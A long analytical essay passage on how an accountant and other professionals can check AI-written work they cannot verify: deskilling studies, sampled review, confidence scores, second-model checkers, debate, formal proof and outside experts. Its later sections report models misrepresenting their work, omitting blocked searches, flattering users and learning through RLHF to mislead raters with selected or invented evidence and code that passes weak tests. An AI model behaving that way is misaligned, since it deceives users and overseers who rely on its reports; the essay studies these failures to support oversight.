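Human experts also share errors, since they learn from the same textbooks and teachers. Once someone discovers an error in a shared model, the developer can fix it or warn every user at once. This helps only if someone is still looking for errors by another method. A profession that relies heavily on one or two models therefore has a reason to keep some people working independently, even if their answers are less accurate on average.

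### How reviewers lose the ability to review

Those people may be hard to find if everyone uses the model every day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly concerned industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But an operator who rarely does the work by hand gradually loses the skill. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than before.

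Bainbridge also noticed the problem described at the start of this section. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the system makes decisions faster or from more information than the operator can handle, the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is a plausibility check and not an independent one.

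She warned that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants manually, and that their successors would never have had that practice. If her argument applies to professional work, experts' own standards, which Stein sees as a safeguard, may last only as long as the experts keep practising, and new entrants may never acquire them.

The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,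 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The confidence interval for the six-point drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The drop may reflect a loss of skill or attention, but the study cannot establish that. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The clinics also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, the later examinations found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI in the earlier period, which suggests that something besides reliance on the tool had changed.

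Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something and looked less carefully when it was switched off. If so, they might recover quickly with practice. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then test all of them without it on the same recorded examinations.

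Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial on a related problem, reported in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on how the library worked, including questions on reading code and finding errors.

Programmers who had used AI learned less, scoring 50 percent on average compared with 67 percent for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to review AI code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

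Participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who generated code and then asked questions about it, typically scored 65 percent or more, while those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40 percent. However, participants chose their own approach, and each group had only a few people. The more curious programmers may have asked better questions and might have learned more anyway.

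The trial also measured only what people learned in about an hour, so it doesn't show what happens over a year of using AI, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Some of the AI group might have learned the library later, when they had to fix something. Still, because the trial assigned people at random, it is better evidence than the colonoscopy study is that AI use can reduce skill, at least among people who are just learning.

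Even a moderate loss of skill would make review less useful. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the accountant's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent while the AI's stays at 90. She now disagrees with it on 42 questions, but she is right on only six of them. If she sends every disagreement to the local adviser, she pays for seven checks per error found, up from about five, and misses one more error than before.

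Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A firm could similarly have staff write some memos without AI. Using the earlier figures for the tax specialist, writing one memo in ten without AI would add about 15 minutes to the average time per memo. That is little extra time to spend if it keeps her able to find errors, but nobody has measured how much practice a reviewer needs. This approach would not work for the accountant, because she never had the ability to check foreign tax law.

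## Ways to gain assurance without redoing the work

A professional who lacks the expertise or time to judge a document can still gather evidence about its quality. She can test a sample of similar documents, review only the parts most likely to be wrong, or ask another model to look for faults. For some work she can run a mechanical test, and for the rest she can pay an expert to answer a few narrow questions.

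### Checking a sample

A firm that uses a model for the same task many times can have a specialist thoroughly check a random sample of the outputs and use the results to judge the rest. Suppose the specialist checks 300 memos and finds no material errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 sound memos would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the firm has a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the error rate. After n checks with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 such checks, the bound is about 10 percent. If one of the 300 memos had an error, the bound would be about 1.6 percent.

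This assumes that the specialist finds every error. If she finds only half, 300 clean checks show that the rate of errors she can detect is at most 1 percent, so the bound on all errors doubles to 2 percent. For someone with the accountant's 20 percent detection rate, it would be 5 percent. If the specialist can never spot a missing exemption, she cannot learn from clean checks how often the memos omit one, however many she does.

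The bound also applies only to the kind of work in the sample. The models that Ahuja tested, for example, were much better at extracting fields than at reconciling balances. One of them was right on 93 percent of items across all the tasks but on only 32 percent of the reconciliations. A firm that checked 300 extracted fields and found no errors would have a bound of 1 percent for extraction and none for reconciliation. If ten of the 300 clean checks were reconciliations instead, the bound for reconciliation would still be about 26 percent.

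For the accountant, a memo about a new country is a new kind of task, and so is a memo from a new version of the model. She may also ask for only a few foreign memos a year, which is too few to sample. Even a firm with a good record knows only how often its memos are wrong, not whether a particular memo is. Knowing the error rate may be enough for a thousand small documents, where the losses average out, but it is less likely to be enough for one large share sale.

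### Reviewing only the uncertain parts

If a tool's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a reviewer can start with the least confident items and stop partway. In July 2026, Ahuja measured how much work this saves on tasks that included extraction, reconciliation, screening names against a list and classifying clients under European rules. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, then applied it to the other half. The threshold aimed to keep errors among the unreviewed items to at most 1 percent of all items.

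| Tool | Share of output to review | Combinations of model and task that stayed within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cites a passage and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rereads and corrects its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The rereading step took more than twice as long as the plain tool and saved little further review. Ahuja singles it out for failing to hold the error limit, but it held it in only one fewer combination than the plain tool.

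The 100 percent figure largely follows from the rules of the test, which allowed an item to be skipped only because of stated confidence. A firm that knew its tool made no extraction errors could skip those items without any confidence scores. The 49 percent figure is more informative, but it is calculated as if every reviewed item were correct. About 5 percent of the second tool's answers were wrong. If 1 percentage point of those errors were in the skipped half and the reviewer missed 30 percent of the rest, about 2.3 percent of all items would still be wrong.

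The confidence scores were also fairly weak. A useful score should usually be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the second tool's score was higher for the right one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For summaries of real fund filings, the figure across the tools that stated confidence was 52 percent, so a reviewer could not safely have used the scores to skip checking anything.

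Asking the same question many times may give a better signal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system at Google DeepMind check 1,918 factual sentences 50 times each, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

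Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they saw its verdict and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people gained practice. The researchers picked the confidence threshold after seeing which worked best on these sentences, so a firm that had to choose one in advance, as in Ahuja's test, would probably gain a little less.

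Better models may leave less for untrained reviewers to add. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that accepting the confident verdicts of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and sending the rest to people gave 74.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.3 percent for accepting every verdict. They estimated that this advantage would almost disappear with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. Their reviewers were members of the public, however, and a tax specialist could add much more on the uncertain cases.

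Selective review can't catch everything, even when a specialist does it. Confidence scores apply only to statements in the memo, so an exemption the memo omits has no score.

### A second model as checker

A second model can read a memo in seconds, but it may catch very few errors by reading alone. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer could look up a limited number of figures in each business brief. It caught none of the 25 defective briefs with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The accountant should therefore ask a checking model to open the statute and quote it, because a model that only rereads her memo is only checking whether it sounds plausible.

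Letting the model work longer also helps. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked right but were wrong, and reports that every model caught more of them with more effort, but also cost more.

The benefit of using a different company's model is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an Anthropic model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper Google model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the best pairing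 missed more than 40 percent of the errors.

Models often miss the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 0.6 percent of the questions. They were both wrong 7.7 times as often, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

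The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote accordingly raised accuracy only to 93.3 percent. Using models from different companies made little difference in this test, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Both studies found more shared errors among more accurate models. So if leading models share errors on tax questions as they did in this test, three of them agreeing that the client's sale is taxable gives the accountant little more evidence than one would.

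Models may overlap even more in what they miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three AI reviewers together raised 3.1 distinct issues per paper, while three human reviewers raised 11.5. The AI reviewers tended to raise the same well-known problems. If one model overlooks an exemption because few sources discuss it, the others may too.

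Checkers can also be misled by false reassurances in the work they are checking. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models short programs to inspect for security flaws, along with notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported that a safety check was present. These lowered the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. Notes falsely reporting that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate request, and then showing it the notes it had refuted, raised its accuracy with false reassurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

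A sentence such as "we have reviewed all exemptions and none applies" could mislead an AI checker in the same way. The accountant could remove that sentence before asking for a review. Better still, she could give the second model only the facts of the sale and ask how the country taxes it.

People may check less carefully if they believe a system has already done the checking. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, warn that careful checking then seems less worthwhile. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants put in 9 to 11 percent less effort when they could see the AI's assessment, and the reduced effort caused a modest loss of accuracy. The same paper cites an earlier study in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40 percent.

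Whether this cancels the benefit depends on the size of the drop. Suppose the tax specialist finds 70 percent of material errors alone, and an AI checker first removes half of them at random. If she works as carefully as before, 15 percent of the original errors get through instead of 30. If her detection rate falls by 10 percent, to 63 percent, 18.5 percent get through. If it falls by 40 percent, to 42 percent, 29 percent get through, almost as many as without the AI checker.

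### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, critique, a model lists the faults it finds in an output and a person decides which are real. This works well when each fault is easier to confirm than to find. If the model reports that the memo ignores a named article of the tax code, a local adviser can check this in minutes by reading the article. A good criticism can therefore show that the memo is wrong, but an empty list of faults proves very little. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise other models' output. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

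In the debate method, two copies of a model receive opposite answers to defend, such as "the sale is taxable" and "the sale is exempt". They argue for a fixed number of rounds, each replying to the other, and a person who doesn't know the answer picks a winner. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the side defending the true answer will usually win. Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

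*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 people, half of whom held sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two debaters or one adviser, all versions of GPT-4o with access to sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 507 people, using unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

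| Study and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies found that debate helped and a single adviser did not. An adviser could also do harm. In Rahman's study, only 49 percent of judges who started with the right answer kept it when an adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. In Carro's study, judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but letting the judges discuss the question with each other added nothing.

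These gains are real, but they start from a low baseline. Judging from the percentages, Carro's main debate test had about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6 percent is clearly better than a coin toss. More importantly, a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. The accountant's model is probably right much more often than that, so she needs to know whether debate beats accepting its answer. Carro and colleagues also used five commercial models as judges. Before seeing any debate, and when the researchers had not given them a prior belief, these models answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly, so a person who wanted the right answer would have done far better to ask one of them.

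In the second study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

Participants got 74 percent right, while accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for some of its claims and took this as support for its conclusion. Half of the participants also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to investigate, but they did no better. In the second wave, participants earned $15 for each right answer and still showed the same pattern.

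An accountant who spent 20 minutes looking up the memo's statutes could easily make this mistake. She would find that the provisions exist and roughly match the memo's account, and feel surer that no exemption applies, despite finding no evidence about exemptions. Ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer got 73 percent right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen it, though ten people are too few to show that research works better without the AI's answer.

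In Recchia's first study, 192 people chatted with an older OpenAI model about four such questions each, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who did were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73 percent, no better than the model's 75 percent. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method were more accurate than a frontier model that chose its answers freely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

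For now, a debate is a poor way for the accountant to decide whether the memo is right, but it may help her find something for an expert to check. A model told to argue that the sale is exempt has to search for an exemption. If it names one, she has a specific provision to send to an adviser. If it finds none, she has learned little, because it may have missed the same rule the memo missed.

### Tests and formal proof

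The result of a mechanical test doesn't depend on how polished the work is. Programmers constantly test new code, for example by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of 1,750 trials in which one model submitted its work as finished every time, but only 44 percent of it passed an outside test. The model's decision to submit was therefore poor evidence that the task was complete. But passing a test means little unless the test resembles the real task and rejects wrong work. The accountant could run the memo's calculation on a worked example from the foreign tax authority. If the results matched, she would know that the formula was right for that example, but not whether her client's sale was the same kind of case.

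Formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee. Mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and the accepted axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A reader who trusts the kernel and has confirmed that the proof adds no assumptions of its own can rule out logical gaps without following the argument or trusting its author, however long the proof is.

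In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents had done most of the search. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) explains that the computer confirms the proof is valid for the statement as someone encoded it, but mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement expresses the problem they meant and what the result contributes to their understanding.

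A small difference in the statement can matter a great deal. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same claim without an outside force is a different and stronger theorem. Lean would check a proof of either, but it would not detect that a reader had confused them. Comparing the statement with the intended problem requires someone who understands the problem, but it takes much less work than checking the proof because the statement is usually far shorter.

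The work of checking also adds up. A month after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. They were at different stages of verification, and some were later revised or withdrawn. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checks that people put off while already relying on the result.

Ordinary tests have the same weakness as formal statements, because a person has to decide what counts as correct. Ahuja checked the study's statistics with two separate programs and traced every number in the paper to a verified source. These checks all passed even though one answer key was wrong. It classified a client as meeting size thresholds when the client's figures were below them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja found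 the error only after noticing that the result looked implausible.

Someone could in principle write a country's tax rules in a formal language and prove that, under those rules, the client owes a certain amount. The proof would rule out mistakes in applying the rules. But if the person who encoded them had left out an exemption, the tax could be wrong even though the proof was valid. Fahn and Li also point out that most work in organisations, such as strategy and policy analysis, depends on judgement and context that nobody can formalise. They suggest firms put more effort into deciding beforehand what a correct result would be. This helps with a tax calculation but less with advice on whether to restructure before a sale.

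### An outside expert for the parts that matter

Hiring an expert costs more than these other checks, but the accountant doesn't need one to review everything. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers record which claims each conclusion depends on and who has checked them. They would also have a suitable reviewer examine any claim outside a researcher's expertise before the project passes a "decision gate", a point after which later work relies on that claim. For the accountant, the gate is when her client commits to the sale. The filing deadline can be checked afterwards, but the exemption has to be checked before then because the client may want to change the date or terms of the sale to qualify for it.

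She could ask a local adviser which provisions govern this sale and whether any exemption or special rule could apply. Narrow questions like these save money, but she may not know what to ask. It costs little more to add an open question, such as "What else about this client or this sale would you need to know?" This partly protects her, because the adviser can then raise a problem that neither she nor the model has thought of.

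The order in which he sees the facts and the memo may also matter. Specialists can give up right answers after seeing wrong ones, as the radiologists and dermatologists did in earlier experiments. If she sends only the facts first and the memo later, she can compare his own view with the memo. She should also ask whether he has read the current law himself. If he put her question to the same model, she would be paying him to repeat the memo's errors.

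### The accountant's checking plan

She should start with what she can settle herself. In ten minutes she can compare the facts in the memo with the client's file, redo the arithmetic and confirm that the three provisions exist. She can then take another ten minutes to give a different company's model the facts, without the memo, and ask how the country taxes the sale. She also asks it for the strongest case that the sale is exempt, with the text of any provision that case relies on. She adds any disagreement with the memo, and any exemption the second model names, to the list for the adviser. She shouldn't try to decide these points by reading more of the models' arguments.

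Whether she should then pay for an hour of the adviser's time depends on what an error would cost. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures: 20 percent of memos contain a material error, her own ten-minute check finds 15 percent of errors, and the adviser finds 70 percent. It also assumes that the second model finds 30 percent of the errors she missed and that the three checks work independently.

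| Way of working | Expected minutes if a missed error costs 10 hours | Expected minutes if it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 130 | 1,210 |
| Her own check and a second model | 109 | 751 |
| Her own check, a second model and the adviser | 126 | 319 |

If a missed error would mean a ten-hour loss, only the two quick checks are worth making. An hour of the adviser's time becomes worthwhile when the loss exceeds about 13.5 hours, or about 25.5 hours if his time costs twice as much as hers. The tax on a large share sale could easily exceed either figure, so in the running example she should pay him.

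The quick checks may add less than the table suggests once she has decided to consult the adviser. If they find only errors that he would have found anyway, the total for the larger loss is 463 minutes, compared with 443 for the adviser alone. They would then be useful mainly for catching errors he cannot see, such as a purchase date that disagrees with the contract in her file. The second model may also raise false alarms that she cannot resolve, each of which takes up some of his hour.

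If she gets more work from the same country, she should keep a record of what the adviser finds. If the adviser finds no material errors in 30 similar memos, and the detection rate is 70 percent, the upper bound on the model's error rate would be about 14 percent. That is still too high to skip the adviser on a large sale, but it might be low enough on small ones, as long as the sales remain similar and the model stays the same.

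## What a model can do for a user who cannot check it

The model that writes the accountant's memo has information she lacks, such as which pages it opened, which searches failed and which facts it assumed. If the memo includes that information, she can decide much better what to check and how to use the adviser's hour.

### Two openings for the same memo

Suppose the model has read the foreign tax statute but could not open the tax authority's database of rulings. It also doesn't know where the client lives. It could begin the memo like this:

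> The gain on your client's shares is taxable at 20 percent under Articles 12, 31 and 47 of the Income Tax Act. We have reviewed all exemptions and none applies. On a gain of $500,000 the tax is $100,000, payable within 60 days of the sale.

Or it could begin like this:

> The gain is probably taxable at 20 percent, which is $100,000 on $500,000. I am about 75 percent confident in this. The rate comes from Article 31 (link to the official text), which I read in the original language. I found no exemption in the statute for shares held for six years, but I could not open the tax authority's database of rulings to check there. I also assumed that your client lives outside the country, because your request did not say. If there is an exemption or he lives in the country, the tax could be very different. I suggest asking a local tax adviser before he signs whether any exemption or special rule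 covers a foreign resident selling shares he has held for six years.

Both openings come from the same research and reach the same conclusion, so if the rulings contain an exemption, both are wrong. But after reading the second, the accountant can open Article 31, look up the client's residence in her own file and send the adviser a narrow question. The first gives her no reason to do any of this. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in conversation often draw conclusions from what the other party leaves out. A reader of the first opening would reasonably assume that no search had failed.

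The second opening also separates the claims that could change the tax from the many that could not. This matters because even when a memo is justified in stating each claim confidently, its conclusion may warrant much less confidence. If the conclusion requires five claims to be true, and each independently has a 95 percent chance, the conclusion has only a 77 percent chance (0.95^5).

Whether the model should recommend an adviser depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. In the earlier example, the adviser found 70 percent of material errors in an hour. When the memo has a 96 percent chance of being right, his check is worth about 165 minutes if a missed error would waste 100 hours, but only 14 minutes if it would waste ten. If the user hasn't said how large the sale is, the model should ask.

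### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 memos a 75 percent chance of being correct, about 75 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. A user can't tell from the result of a single memo whether a model is calibrated or overconfident.

Calibration alone is not enough to make stated confidence useful. Suppose two models each write 100 memos and each gets 80 right.

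| Model | Stated confidence | Memos | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 96% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| B | 64% | 50 | 32 | 18 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only B's figures help anyone decide which memos to check. With the ten-hour loss used earlier, having a specialist check all of A's memos saves about 19 hours in total compared with checking none. Checking only the 50 memos that B was less sure of saves about 57 hours.

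Real models do less well than B. In Ahuja's tests, stated confidence was only a weak guide to which answers were right. Ibrahim and colleagues say language models cannot express uncertainty reliably, citing Zhou and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models rarely expressed uncertainty without being asked and that, when they were asked for their confidence, an average of 47 percent of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. None of these results covers foreign tax, and the accountant has little reason to take a stated 75 percent literally.

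The evidence on how readers respond is somewhat better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, but fewer. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

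Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), people were better at judging whether the answers were right. A model may therefore have useful information about its own uncertainty that its usual prose doesn't convey.

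Zhou and colleagues' participants, by contrast, relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. Reliance probably depends on both the wording and the task. All three experiments used short questions, so they are weak evidence of how an accountant would respond to a sentence expressing doubt in a four-page memo.

### When training rewards persuasion

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. This works well if the raters can recognise a good answer, but if they can't, the model can get higher ratings by becoming more convincing.

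Suppose raters approve every right answer and half of the wrong ones. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right receives 80 approvals. If training raises its right answers to 70, it receives 85. If it still gets 60 right but its errors become harder to spot, so that raters approve three quarters of them, it receives 90. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the second change more than the first, even if nobody wants a deceptive model.

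In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and write programs. People then had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

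The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tried on it. The accountant's ordinary checks could miss both problems. A memo could quote a real provision that supports its conclusion and leave out one that doesn't, and she would still find no error when she redid the arithmetic.

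The experiment shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in current models, because the models tested were small and the raters had little time. Developers now also train models on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code with thorough tests, where persuasion does not improve the score. A tax memo has no such automatic test, so the problem is more likely to remain there.

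OpenAI faced a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and concluded that these had probably weakened the part that discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI released the update before catching the problem, even though flattery is easier to notice than a well-defended error.

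Automatic marking can discourage honesty as well. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know". They proposed deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

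This remedy needs someone who knows the right answers. A developer could use it to train a model on questions about foreign exemptions, but only after paying tax lawyers to write the questions and mark the answers. Ratings from people like the accountant would be much cheaper, but they would partly reward the first memo opening.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of the spec's five main values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. Under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt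 jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The first memo opening fails on all of these because it claims a review of exemptions that the model did not complete.

The accountant asked only for a memo, so she never told the model to list its failed searches. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A professional who will sign the memo would want to know about the database, so a model that understood her purpose would mention it.

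Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need it, in cases they did not fully anticipate. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user. In the accountant's case, it should recommend the adviser and explain why, then still finish the memo if she declines.

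The case is harder when a user asks for a confident, client-ready tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March about the previous version of the spec, distinguishes tone, which a model may adjust from context, from truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can override. Under that distinction, her request could change the memo's wording but should not remove the unresolved exemption.

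Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for nearly the same behaviour on this subject as OpenAI does, although Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and volunteer information the user would want. Its standards of good professional work include honesty about what one did and didn't do, one's confidence and any mistakes.

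Anthropic also accepts that people will depend on Claude without checking it, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to Hardwig's and Goldman's view of experts. A model can help users adjust their trust by stating its confidence accurately, but they also need evidence from outside the model that those statements are accurate.

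Both documents describe what the developers intend. OpenAI wrote in March that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and gave several reasons. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the opposite, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The last is the most worrying for the accountant, because trainers will rarely have been able to mark answers to questions like hers.

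### Obstacles that models leave out

The second memo opening helps only if the model actually read Article 31. A model can write that it has checked something when it has not. Forkast, a news site, describes a case from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model updated a research draft to say, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that its script had inserted the expected result, which nobody could have learned from reading the draft.

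OpenAI now tests whether its models misrepresent their work. In its September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says such misrepresentation interferes with people's ability to supervise a model. One test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, for example about completed actions or checks. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on these tasks. In another test, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is broken. Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

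This is good evidence of improvement between the two models on these tests. But a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, since a fourfold drop could be from 40 percent to 10 or from 0.4 percent to 0.1. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. The rates in ordinary use should be lower, but the accountant cannot tell by how much.

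In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem called "Blocker Deception".

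A missing file causes much the same problem as the rulings database that would not open. The model may do sensible work with what it has, and every sentence in the memo may be true, but the reader will think the search was more complete than it was. The finding also shows that models don't automatically become more honest in this way as they become more capable.

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could often report an obstacle when told to. The accountant could similarly ask the model to list every source it could not open, every fact it assumed and every question it left unresolved. This takes her a minute, although OpenAI's result for coding doesn't show that it would work as well for tax research.

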